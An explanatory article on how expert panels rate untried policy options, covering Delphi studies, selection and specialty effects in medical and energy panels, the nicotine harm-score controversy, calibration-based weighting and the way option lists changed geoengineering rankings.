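# Biases in Expert Ratings of the Risk, Cost and Success of Policy Options

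## What do experts do when they rate policy options?

Governments, research funders and companies often have to choose between policies before anyone has tried them. Data on a new tax, a chemical ban or a licensing scheme may take years to arrive, if they arrive at all, so decision-makers often ask experts. Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgments where data are missing or insufficient. The experts whose ratings the organisers use form the panel, whether they meet as a group, sit for interviews or fill in a form alone. The panel rates each policy or measure (an option) on qualities such as risk, cost or chance of success (the criteria). The result is usually a table of scores, and often a ranking.

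### The main formats

In a one-off survey, each expert answers a questionnaire once. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds, and between rounds they see a summary of the panel's answers and may revise their own. In principle the rounds continue until the answers settle, but *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe, 2001) reports that organisers seldom repeat the questionnaire more than once or twice.

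The systems researcher Murray Turoff introduced a variant, the policy Delphi, in 1969 and described it in a chapter of the handbook *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975). Earlier Delphi studies mostly sought consensus on technical questions. Turoff wanted the strongest opposing views on a policy issue, for which he thought there were no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". His panels rate each option separately for desirability (whether they would want it) and feasibility (whether it could be adopted and carried out), because many options are desirable but unfeasible, or the reverse. He defined feasibility broadly, so an option gets the top grade only if it needs no further research, faces no political roadblocks and is acceptable to the public.

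In a structured interview, a researcher takes one expert at a time through a fixed set of questions and can challenge the answers. In multicriteria mapping, a related format, participants also choose the criteria and weights. In probability elicitation, which organisers often combine with an interview, experts give the chance of an event, or a range of values with a probability attached to each part of it. The Carnegie Mellon engineer Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, illustrates the technique with a colleague's drive to the airport. When asked for the longest it could take in normal traffic, the colleague says 45 minutes. The interviewer asks whether it has ever taken longer, and he says it once took 60 minutes and he missed his flight. When asked whether it could take even longer in normal traffic, he says maybe 65 minutes and agrees to make that his maximum. The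 interviewer then asks for the shortest time, then for the probabilities of times in between, and only at the end for a best estimate, since people who begin with a single figure tend to stay too close to it.

### One exercise from start to finish

In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a two-round policy Delphi on European AI regulation, which they report in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). Their account is detailed enough to show where error can enter at each step.

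Ojanen and colleagues emailed 203 experts in universities, think tanks, industry, the European Commission and the European Parliament. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, with 12 answering both, so 29 people took part, one in seven of those invited. Industry supplied two respondents in the first round and one in the second. The choice of whom to invite can introduce error, and so can non-response, if the people who reply think differently from those who do not. Ojanen and colleagues accept that the shortage of industry respondents may have produced more faith in formal regulation. The number of respondents is less of a concern, because Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, put the panel size needed for a fairly stable average at between five and 12. But the percentage of such a panel that holds a view is not an estimate of the percentage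 of all experts who hold it. Morgan advises organisers to recruit people who cover the range of serious views in a field, rather than a representative sample as a pollster would.

The team then made its list by drafting statements from background research, and it tested its questions at a roundtable in Brussels. An option that nobody lists gets no score, however good it is, and experts are poor at noticing such omissions. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) reviews experiments in which both experts and lay people produced only a small part of the possible hypotheses about a problem and were overconfident that their lists were complete. Turoff's remedy was to start with a list and let the panel add to it.

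In the first round, the experts rated probability and desirability, each on a five-step scale. In the second, they mostly rated importance or their agreement with a statement. They did not rate cost in either round, so the results cannot show which option is good value. Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, warns that a group may adopt an objective as a criterion because it favours somebody's "pet" option.

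One statement put to the experts was that the EU's approach would hinder innovation and so lead companies, investors and skilled workers to settle elsewhere. An expert who accepted the first half but doubted the second had no obvious answer to choose. Turoff also left out the neutral answer, to make panellists take a side, but let them choose "no judgment". Ojanen and colleagues kept a midpoint, and 36% of the panel chose it when rating the probability of robust global AI governance by 2030. Some may have meant an even chance, and others that they didn't know. The same problem arose in *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, where the experts wanted an "I don't know" option and disagreed about what counted as a policy action.

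To combine the answers, the team measured what share fell into two neighbouring steps of the scale. It counted more than 80% as high consensus, more than 70% as medium and more than 60% as low. For importance, it also added up the marks. Eighteen experts rated six ways of keeping AI regulation up to date, so the highest possible total for each was 90. A technology-neutral definition of AI and a risk-based approach both got 65. The panel was split on the neutral definition, which a third of the experts gave the top mark and 11% gave the bottom one, but mildly approved of the risk-based approach, which 17% gave the top mark and none gave the bottom one.

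Resources for enforcement had the highest total, with 80, followed by powers to update the law, with 71. The next three totals were 65, 65 and 64, a gap that one expert could close by moving one step on the scale. In the first round, the team had also asked experts to put lists in order, but it dropped this format after some replied that many items deserved equal rank. Citizen participation came last on the ordered list of priorities, although most of the panel had rated new ways for citizens to take part as desirable. Both results can be true, since people may want something and still put other things first, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression.

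Organisers who want a single ranking across several criteria need one more step, weighting. In the usual weighted sum, an option's overall value is

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where each v is the option's score on one criterion, usually from 0 to 100, and each w is the weight of that criterion. Montibeller used this method with UN agencies to rank categories of dry food by the concern they deserved. On burden of disease, dried protein products scored 100 and cereals 45.9, which put cereals fourth of seven. Cereals still came first overall, once trade and vulnerabilities in production and consumption had entered the sum. Two of the four criteria joined the model only during the two-day meeting. Weights express priorities, so panels with identical factual beliefs can produce different rankings.

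### Bias and noise

Errors in ratings can be bias, which pushes ratings in one direction, or noise, which is unwanted scatter between ratings of the same option. Suppose a programme will cost 100 million euros. Three experts who estimate 68, 70 and 72 million have little noise but a large bias. If they instead estimate 60, 100 and 140 million, they have a lot of noise, but their average is exactly right. Averaging over more experts reduces noise if their errors are independent, but it does not reduce a bias they share. Close agreement in a panel is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Experts may also disagree about an option's desirability because they want different things. This disagreement is not noise, because there is no true value for them to estimate.

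Montibeller and von Winterfeldt divide biases by source into cognitive and motivational. A cognitive bias is a systematic gap between a person's answer and the answer a formal rule, such as the laws of probability, would give. Overconfidence is the best documented cognitive bias. Morgan cites 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions, in which people's stated ranges were generally too narrow. A motivational bias arises when people's wishes about an outcome or an option influence their judgment of it. This can be deliberate, as when a contractor underestimates costs to win a bid, but it can also be unconscious. Software teams underestimate how long their projects will take even when they gain nothing by it.

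Some cognitive biases disappear when the organiser splits a question into parts or explains the logic, but Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class every motivational bias as hard to correct. For policy ratings, the most worrying motivational bias is the tendency to shift scores in favour of a preferred option. In 2015 the two researchers found only anecdotal evidence of this, so there is reason to test each set of ratings for it rather than assume it is present whenever an expert has a preference.

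### When experts have knowledge worth eliciting

*Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) is the standard account of when to use expert elicitation. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan recalls that an editor at the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* requested the paper because the journal was getting too many questionable elicitation papers. Elicitation is neither cheap nor easy, and Morgan would use it only when even the best available research will leave too little knowledge for a timely decision.

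There must also be people with predictive expertise, which takes more than knowing a lot about a subject. Morgan is most comfortable with questions of fact that rest on empirical science and well-tested models. The more the answer depends on how individuals and societies behave, the more reason to doubt that anyone can predict it. Policy ratings can involve both kinds of question. A toxicologist may have good grounds for judging whether a lower exposure limit would reduce illness, but hardly any for judging whether a parliament will pass it. If a questionnaire includes both questions, the toxicologist's two answers will look equally authoritative in the results.

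Morgan also insists that experts express probabilities as numbers. Members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board differed by four orders of magnitude on the lowest probability they would call "likely". Every score on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" has the same ambiguity.

Even a careful organiser has to rely on convention for much of the design. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, which combined reviews with controlled experiments, found a lack of evidence for almost every choice of method. Hanea and colleagues list several open questions, including how diverse a panel should be and whether training helps experts avoid biases.

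### What "success" can mean

Even a numerical chance of success is ambiguous until the organisers say what they are assuming. For a policy to reduce harm, somebody must usually adopt it, somebody must enforce it, and it must then have the intended effect. The chance that all three happen is

P(success) = P(adoption) × P(enforcement given adoption) × P(harm reduction given enforcement)

Suppose a ban has a 0.2 chance of adoption, a 0.6 chance of enforcement once adopted, and a 0.7 chance of reducing harm once enforced. Its overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.084. An expert told to assume adoption would answer 0.42, and one told to assume adoption and enforcement would answer 0.7. All three figures follow from the same beliefs, so if the question doesn't specify what to assume, experts who agree completely can give very different answers.

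The assumptions can also reverse a ranking, as a comparison with an invented labelling rule shows.

| | Ban | Labelling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chance of enforcement, if adopted | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Chance of harm reduction, if enforced | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Chance of all three | 0.084 | 0.216 |

A minister who can adopt and enforce either measure should use the third row, where the ban is well ahead, but a charity deciding which campaign to fund should use the last row, where the labelling rule leads. The formula ignores any benefit from a law that firms obey without enforcement. "Harm reduction" also needs a threshold, because a 70% chance of some reduction is different from a 70% reduction.

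The confusion occurs in real questionnaires. Ojanen and colleagues used the same probability scale to ask whether global governance bodies would exist by 2030, which is about adoption, and whether the approach of the EU's AI Act would prove appropriate, which is largely about effect. Asking separately about each step from adoption to effect avoids this. It also guards against the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

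### Why ratings of untried policies are hard to check

A panel that rates untried policies may never learn how accurate it was, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. If nobody adopts an option, a forecast of what it would do if adopted can't be checked. If a government does adopt it, the single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was right. For example, if one expert gave the policy a 0.7 chance of success and another gave it 0.3, a success favours the first expert by only seven to three. Even then, somebody has to estimate how much harm would have occurred without the policy, and the answer may take decades to emerge. Ratings of how desirable a policy is can't be checked against any outcome, even if the policy is adopted.

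Hanea and colleagues therefore say that true validation, which checks experts' estimates of the quantities they were asked about, is very rare. Researchers can instead include seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know, and measure calibration, which is how closely experts' stated probabilities match how often the events occur. This works only to the extent that skill on the seed questions carries over to the real ones, which is hardest to establish for a policy that nobody has tried.

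## How much does the choice of experts change the ratings?

Two panels with equally good credentials might rate the same policy differently. Outcomes rarely reveal whether a panel rated an untried policy well, so people tend to trust the ratings if they trust the experts. Researchers have studied differences between panels most closely in medicine, where doctors from different specialties have rated the same treatments. The specialties' average scores commonly differ by between half a point and a little over one point on a nine-point scale. Industry experts have forecast nuclear power costs about a third higher than academics have.

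### How selection shapes a panel

An organiser first has to decide who counts as an expert. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a chapter on conservation decisions, defines an expert broadly as anyone who knows the subject well enough to understand the question and give an informed answer. Organisers more often go by credentials, but the research reviewed in the chapter typically found no correlation between people's specialty, experience or recommendations from peers and the quality of their judgments under uncertainty.

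Any definition of an expert leaves somebody out. In the 1980s the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a method in which panels judge when a medical procedure is appropriate. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how these panels vary between countries. A Dutch panel on enlarged prostates consisted only of urologists, because Dutch general practitioners do not choose between surgery and milder treatments. A Spanish panel on heart procedures had no internists, for a similar reason, while an American one had two. The panels reflected who does what in each country, but people who already make these decisions may be slow to question how they make them.

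Organisers then usually get names from professional societies, universities or individuals. Nominators can only suggest people they have heard of, which favours the well connected. Fitch and colleagues recommend asking for many nominations and looking for variety in region and type of practice. They also suggest checking informally whether candidates work well with others, and probably avoiding domineering people and those with known rigid views. This screening makes for a better meeting, but it can also remove the strongest dissenters, whom Turoff most wanted on a policy Delphi.

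Experts also select themselves by accepting or declining, so inviting them at random does not guarantee a representative panel. *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) describes an English experiment that invited random samples of GPs and mental health professionals to rate treatments. In the part run by post, only 7.2% of the GPs and 16.8% of the mental health professionals participated. For the groups that met in person, the organisers gave places to the first 14 people to reply.

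Conflicts of interest are hard to screen out. Fitch and colleagues list their absence among the main criteria for choosing panellists, yet most of their panels include doctors who perform the procedure under review and may earn part of their living from it. Excluding these doctors would remove the people with the most direct experience of the procedure. Interests can also make experts harsher. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) found that people subject to performance criteria are more critical of them than other people are.

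### Doctors rating the same procedures

Panels that use the RAND/UCLA method are easy to compare because they can all fill in the same form. Typically, nine doctors rate a procedure for hundreds of patient descriptions, called indications. One indication for heart procedures is a patient with severe angina despite the best drugs, two diseased arteries, a very positive stress test and a low to moderate surgical risk. A score of 1 means the expected harms greatly outweigh the expected benefits, and 9 means the reverse. Each doctor first scores the indications alone, without considering cost, then they all meet to discuss the results and score them again. Unless they disagree too widely, a median of 7 or more makes the procedure appropriate for that patient, a median of 3 or less makes it inappropriate, and anything in between is uncertain.

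*Group Judgments of Appropriateness* (Leape, Park and colleagues, 1992) compared a panel of surgeons with a mixed panel on carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear an artery in the neck. The surgeons judged the operation appropriate more often. *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared two panels on spinal manipulation for low back pain. One nine-member panel had both medical doctors and chiropractors, and the other had only chiropractors. The all-chiropractor panel was more likely to rate an indication appropriate, although both panels rated more indications inappropriate than appropriate.

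Two panels can also differ by chance, even if their members come from the same specialties. To measure this, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, set up three panels of nine for each of two procedures. They drew the members by stratified random sampling from experts nominated by specialty societies. Any two panels agreed on whether a heart procedure was inappropriate in 94% to 96% of scenarios, compared with 70% to 88% for hysterectomy.

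High agreement is less impressive when one answer is much more common than the other, since panels would then often agree by luck. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For spotting inappropriate use, kappa was 0.52 for the heart procedures and 0.51 for hysterectomy, so the heart panels were hardly more consistent than the hysterectomy panels after accounting for chance. The formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement for the heart procedures and 54% for hysterectomy. The heart panels were more consistent about when a procedure was necessary, with a kappa of 0.83.

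Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to the records of real patients. The share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, so one panel could find twice as much overuse as another. The share classed as necessary varied by only 20%. Part of the gap between a surgeon-only panel and a mixed one could therefore come from who happened to sit on each panel.

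Comparing specialties within one panel avoids some of this problem, because everyone rated the same list under the same instructions. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) compares the three vascular surgeons with the six other doctors on a nine-member panel that rated surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysms. *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments* (Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues, 2001) compares the heart surgeons with the cardiologists on a 13-member European panel that rated 842 indications for bypass surgery and angioplasty (widening an artery from inside). Carpenter and colleagues had 346 participants in 20 groups, who rated how far they agreed that a treatment was a good option in each of 64 scenarios. In the table, a positive figure means that the first group gave the higher scores.

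| Treatment | Groups compared | Difference in points, on a scale of 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Aneurysm surgery, appropriateness (Herrin and colleagues) | Vascular surgeons and other doctors | +0.6 |
| Aneurysm surgery, necessity (Herrin and colleagues) | Vascular surgeons and other doctors | +1.0 |
| Bypass surgery (Bernstein and colleagues) | Heart surgeons and cardiologists | +0.59 to +0.69 |
| Angioplasty (Bernstein and colleagues) | Heart surgeons and cardiologists | −0.64 to −1.22 |
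| Cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue (Carpenter and colleagues) | GPs and mental health professionals | −1.2 |
| Antidepressants for chronic fatigue (Carpenter and colleagues) | GPs and mental health professionals | +0.3 |

The heart surgeons scored bypass surgery, their own operation, higher than the cardiologists did, but scored angioplasty lower, so they were not simply more generous raters. *Variations by Specialty in Physician Ratings* (Kahan et al., 1996) likewise found that doctors who perform a procedure rate it higher than primary care doctors do.

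The aneurysm figures look precise because they average hundreds of indications (782 for appropriateness and 221 for necessity), but one side of the comparison comes from only three surgeons. Carpenter and colleagues warn that much of the research in this area understates uncertainty because it treats one person's many ratings as independent. They allowed for this in their own analysis and still found that profession made the largest difference. Age and sex had smaller effects.

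Replacing some panel members with doctors from another specialty changes the panel's average by less than the gap between the specialties. If three more vascular surgeons had replaced three of the other doctors on the aneurysm panel, and each group's average had stayed the same, the overall average for appropriateness would have risen only from 4.7 to 4.9. But a small shift can matter near a cut-off, because a rise in the median from 6 to 7 changes the verdict from uncertain to appropriate.

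Doctors outside the panels show similar patterns. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) asked 1,058 practising doctors in five American states when patients should have coronary angiography (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) after a heart attack. For 17 of 20 indications, their median rating was within one point of a nine-member expert panel's, so the panel was a fair guide to the profession. But for uncomplicated cases, cardiologists who performed invasive procedures rated angiography higher than other cardiologists did. Doctors at hospitals that offered angioplasty and bypass surgery also rated it higher for these cases, while doctors employed by health maintenance organisations, which provide care for a fixed fee, rated it lower. The effect attributed to specialty may therefore come partly from what doctors do each day and who pays them.

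Hutchings and Raine's review covered 22 studies of differences between participants within groups and 30 of differences between groups. Specialty was the only characteristic with general evidence of an effect. Nationality showed no clear pattern.

### Employers, cost forecasts and chemical risks

Cost forecasts are closer to pure questions of fact than judgments about whether something is medically worthwhile, but they also depend on who answers. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three studies with 67 experts from the United States and Europe. The experts estimated the cost in 2030 of building several kinds of reactor, excluding interest during construction, under different levels of public research funding.

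After adjusting for reactor type, research funding and other differences, Díaz Anadón and colleagues found that public-sector experts expected reactors to cost 14% more than academics did, and industry experts 32% more. American experts' median estimates were 22% lower than Europeans'. If academics expected $4,000 per kilowatt, comparable industry experts would expect $5,280, which adds $1.28 billion to the estimated cost of a one-gigawatt reactor. Individual estimates varied far more, from $506 to $14,156 per kilowatt across all the reactors and funding scenarios. On a small panel, which individuals are chosen could easily matter more than where they work.

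Experts also differ in how sure they are. Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, pooled 16 studies in which 169 experts forecast the costs of five energy technologies. They measured each expert's uncertainty as

U = (P90 − P10) / P50

where P50 is the expert's middle estimate and P10 and P90 are the low and high ones, with a 10% chance that the true cost lies below P10 and a 10% chance that it lies above P90. Academics and public-sector experts generally gave wider ranges than private-sector experts. People's ranges are usually too narrow, which is some reason to be wary of the more confident group. But the forecasts are for 2030, so nobody can yet say which group was better calibrated.

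These effects vary from one technology to another. In *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions*, Verdolini, Diaz Anadon and colleagues found that neither employer nor nationality affected central estimates of the cost of solar power. An organiser therefore can't use the 32% gap from nuclear power to correct industry forecasts in general.

Experts' judgments of chemical risk also vary with their employer. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and found that those who worked in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than those who worked in universities or government. The survey cannot show whether working in industry changes toxicologists' views or industry attracts people who were already less worried. Either way, a panel recruited mainly from industry would probably give lower risk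 ratings. The toxicologists also disagreed sharply about how well animal studies predict effects on people, so a panel of only three or four could easily misrepresent the profession's views.

### The nicotine panel

In 2014, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt and 11 co-authors published *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach*. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods that includes the weighted sum Montibeller used to rank foods. The Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, a British group that Nutt founded, convened the panel. The organisers tried to cover many disciplines but had no formal criterion for recruiting members.

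The panel scored 12 products on 14 criteria, seven for harm to users and seven for harm to others. On each criterion, the most harmful product scored 100, and zero meant no harm. The panel then agreed on weights for the criteria. Cigarettes scored 100 overall, small cigars 64, pipes 21 and e-cigarettes about 4. Nutt and his co-authors acknowledged that they lacked hard evidence on most of the criteria for most of the products.

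In August 2015, Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, published an evidence review in which Ann McNeill, Peter Hajek and colleagues endorsed an earlier estimate that e-cigarettes were around 95% less harmful than smoking. Nutt's panel was a main source for that estimate. The agency featured the figure in its publicity, and it became one of the best-known numbers in the British debate about vaping. The panel's score included harm to other people as well as to users, and it depended on how much weight the panellists gave to each kind of harm, but a smoker would naturally read the figure as a cut in the risk of disease.

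A 2015 editorial in *The Lancet* objected that the panellists had no prespecified expertise in tobacco control and almost no evidence of harm to go on. Martin McKee and Simon Capewell made similar criticisms in the *BMJ*. Critics also pointed to some panellists' disclosed links with companies that sold e-cigarettes or treatments for smokers. In *Invalidity of an Oft-Cited Estimate of the Relative Harms of Electronic Cigarettes*, Eissenberg, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2020) added that the devices and the evidence had changed since the panel met.

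McNeill and Hajek replied that chemical evidence also supported the figure. The harmful substances in cigarette smoke were either absent from e-cigarette vapour or present, mostly at levels well below 5% of those in smoke, and the main chemicals found only in vapour had no known link to serious risk. This is a better defence than vouching for the panel, because anyone can check it without knowing who the panellists were. It is good evidence that vaping is much less harmful than smoking, but it doesn't establish that the right score is 4 rather than, say, 10, because some effects may take decades of use to appear and the weights depend partly on values.

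Arguing over the panel's membership could not show how accurate its score was, because experts can be right or wrong whether or not they have a financial interest. The organisers could have learned more by using Shekelle and colleagues' design, recruiting two more panels by the same rules, asking them to score the same products, and seeing how much the figure for e-cigarettes changed.

### When is a difference bias, and when is it knowledge?

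If two groups disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Surgeons may overrate their own operation because they profit from it or want to believe in their work. They may also know things that other doctors don't, such as how much the operation has improved. Nemet and colleagues make a similar point about energy experts in industry, who probably work at a different stage of a technology's development, go to different conferences and talk to different colleagues, and so have different information.

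The direction of a difference between groups of experts can hint at its cause. Industry experts give high estimates of nuclear costs, which does not suggest that they are promoting their own technology. Their estimates may come from experience of building reactors, but high estimates could also strengthen a case for subsidies. Researchers can find a motive for almost any answer after the fact, so an explanation based on motive is more convincing if they predict the direction before they see the ratings.

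Comparing ratings with outside evidence is a better test. In the English experiment with GPs and mental health professionals, the ratings of the 16 groups that met in person agreed with the research evidence in only 51% of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely in groups that received a literature review, which suggests that some of the error came from missing information. It was also more likely when the evidence fitted what clinicians already believed, which suggests that information is not always enough. GP-only groups agreed with the evidence more often than mixed groups, so adding a second profession does not guarantee greater accuracy.

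Some differences in ratings come from values rather than from bias or knowledge. RAND's researchers defined a procedure as appropriate if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms by a "sufficiently wide margin". Two doctors can agree on every probability and still disagree about how wide the margin should be. An organiser can separate factual disagreements from value disagreements by asking for factual estimates first and an overall verdict afterwards. If groups of experts agree on the facts but not on the verdict, better data will not resolve their disagreement.

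### Balanced panels or tested experts?

The two main remedies for a lopsided panel are to balance it, with equal numbers from each relevant group, or to test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, describe balance as a way to reach political consensus, in which each group of stakeholders has an equal say. Their own aim is what they call rational consensus, in which everyone agrees on a method for combining the experts' answers before knowing the result, and the method includes a test against known facts.

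In their method, experts answer each seed question with three values: a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle estimate, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the expert's stated probabilities were right.

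Suppose one expert's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1, and another's are 5, 5, 5 and 5. The first expert's calibration score is about 0.83. The second's is about 0.0001, because half the answers fell outside that expert's ranges. The method multiplies each calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. Calibration scores vary much more than the second score does, so experts cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

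The case for testing experts is strongest when credentials are a poor guide to accuracy, as research on experts' judgments suggests they are. Testing also spares organisers from guessing whose interests have distorted their answers. Experts keep or lose their say depending on how well they answer the seed questions, whatever their eminence or conflicts of interest. Cooke and Goossens make fairness one of their conditions, meaning that organisers should not prejudge experts before processing their assessments. Fitch and colleagues' advice to avoid people with rigid views fits poorly with that condition.

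But the test questions have to be relevant to the expert's field, because Cooke and Goossens report that performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance there. They accept that organisers should choose another goal if no suitable seed questions exist. Most of the experts in their database assessed physical and technical hazards, such as nuclear accidents, volcanoes and dams, where related measurements are often available. For a new policy, the closest equivalents may be the costs and effects of past policies, and skill at estimating those may not carry over. An expert could also be well calibrated on neutral questions and still give a biased answer about a policy they favour.

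Balancing a panel requires no seed questions, and the groups affected may be more willing to accept the result. Hutchings and Raine prefer panels with several specialties because such panels can take account of a wider range of opinions. However, someone has to decide which groups deserve seats. If a panel on pesticide rules has three manufacturers, three farmers and three environmental campaigners, two-thirds of its members sell or use pesticides. Equal numbers also cancel out biases only if the biases are opposite and about the same size.

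Organisers can combine the two approaches by recruiting a balanced panel and then weighting each expert's estimates by performance on closely related seed questions. They can do this for estimates of a policy's likely cost or its effect on illness. Desirability has no true value to test against, so for those ratings they have to rely on balance and should publish each group's ratings separately. Herrin and colleagues found that their panel's summary scores had concealed a marked disagreement between the vascular surgeons and the other doctors, which explained why the panel's ratings differed so much from the recommendations of the surgeons' own societies.

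## How does the list of options change the ratings?

Even a balanced panel of well-tested experts can rate only the options on its list. The organiser decides which options to include, how finely to divide them and how concretely to describe each one. Each of these decisions can change the results even when the experts' beliefs stay the same. Climate geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate system on a large scale to moderate global warming, is a useful case because two British projects rated some of the same techniques four years apart and came to very different conclusions.

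### Geoengineering with and without the alternatives

Some geoengineering methods take carbon dioxide out of the air, and others reflect sunlight back into space. The best-known reflective method is stratospheric aerosol injection, which would imitate a volcanic eruption by releasing sulphate particles high in the atmosphere. A working group of 12 academics scored nine geoengineering methods for the Royal Society's *Geoengineering the climate* (2009), rating their effectiveness, affordability, timeliness and safety from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). For comparison, it also scored three methods that it counted as mitigation, which usually means cutting emissions and protecting the forests and soils that absorb them. The table gives the scores for six of the 12 methods and adds a simple total.

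| Method | Effectiveness | Affordability | Timeliness | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratospheric aerosols | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Carbon dioxide capture from the air | 4 | 1.9 | 2 | 5 | 12.9 |
| Space reflectors | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 9.5 |
| Biochar (charcoal added to soil) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Afforestation (comparison) | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Carbon capture at source (comparison) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |

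The Royal Society did not add up the scores, because it saw no common measure for the four criteria. It called early cuts in emissions the safest and most predictable response to climate change, but noted that aerosols came nearest to an ideal method. A ranking by total score would depend on which options were listed. Aerosols have the highest total among the nine geoengineering methods, but when the comparison methods are included, carbon capture at source scores higher and afforestation ties with aerosols. The list did not include wind power, energy saving or carbon taxes.

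*A review of climate geoengineering appraisals* (Bellamy, Chilvers and colleagues, 2012) found that researchers had almost always assessed a single geoengineering method or compared geoengineering methods only with each other, mostly on technical criteria. A working paper on the same review, *Appraising Geoengineering* (2012), attributed much of the variation between appraisals to framing effects that were usually hidden.

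### How multicriteria mapping works

The reviewers turned to multicriteria mapping, which Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex had developed in the 1990s, to widen the comparison. *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) was an early application of the method, to genetically modified (GM) oilseed rape. Stirling and Sue Mayer, the director of the campaign group GeneWatch UK, asked how the GM crop compared with other ways of growing oilseed rape, whereas regulators usually asked whether a GM crop was safe. Three of their six options were GM, with different labelling, monitoring and controls on where farmers could plant. The other three were organic farming, integrated pest management and conventional farming. According to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*, the 12 interviewees came from GM firms, government bodies, scientific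 advisory committees, universities and environmental organisations.

Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025), in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, set out the steps of an interview:

1. The researcher presents core options, which every participant rates so that the results are comparable. Participants may then add options of their own.
2. Participants choose their own criteria. They can also set principles, which rule out an unacceptable option however well it does on everything else.
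3. Participants give each option two scores on each criterion, one under optimistic assumptions and one under pessimistic assumptions, and explain both.
4. Participants weight the criteria by importance.
5. The software calculates a range for each option, and participants go back and change earlier answers if the ranking does not reflect their view.

The calculation is the weighted sum that Montibeller used for foods, done once with the pessimistic scores and once with the optimistic ones. Suppose a participant gives effectiveness a weight of 0.6 and environmental safety a weight of 0.4. Wind power scores 50 to 60 on effectiveness and 70 to 90 on safety, so its weighted score ranges from 58 to 72. Aerosols score 40 to 95 and 10 to 50, so their range is 28 to 77. Wind power has the higher midpoint, but aerosols would score higher if the optimistic assumptions about them proved right, which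 a single score per option would not show.

Choosing the core options is the main power the researcher keeps. Coburn and colleagues suggest a maximum of about six options for non-specialists, covering the main ways in which people's proposals differ. They also advise researchers to ask themselves what the most obvious omission is.

In the GM interviews, even members of the same scientific advisory committees disagreed radically about which issues to include and how much each mattered. A later article, *GM crops: good or bad?* (Mayer and Stirling, 2004), describes a dispute over what GM crops should be compared with. British field trials had found that GM herbicide-tolerant beet and spring oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than conventional varieties, while GM maize was better. Some scientists objected that the trials should have compared the GM crops with conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant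 varieties. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the one these scientists wanted would isolate the effect of genetic modification, while the one in the trials was closer to the choice farmers faced.

### What happened to the geoengineering rankings

In *‘Opening up’ geoengineering appraisal*, Bellamy, Chilvers and colleagues (2013) interviewed 12 specialists and stakeholders from universities, industry, government and civil society. The seven core options were voluntary low-carbon living, offshore wind, a new carbon market, biochar, carbon dioxide capture from the air, stratospheric aerosols and business as usual.

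The three mitigation options usually ranked above the three geoengineering options, although one participant, from an engineering institution, ranked them the other way round. Aerosols did about as badly as business as usual, which was nearly always last. Four participants ruled out aerosols on principle, and five ruled out business as usual. The ranges were wide, so the best rating for a low-ranked option was often higher than the worst rating for a high-ranked one. In *Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change* (Bellamy, Chilvers and Vaughan, 2014), a group of citizens in Norfolk also preferred mitigation to geoengineering.

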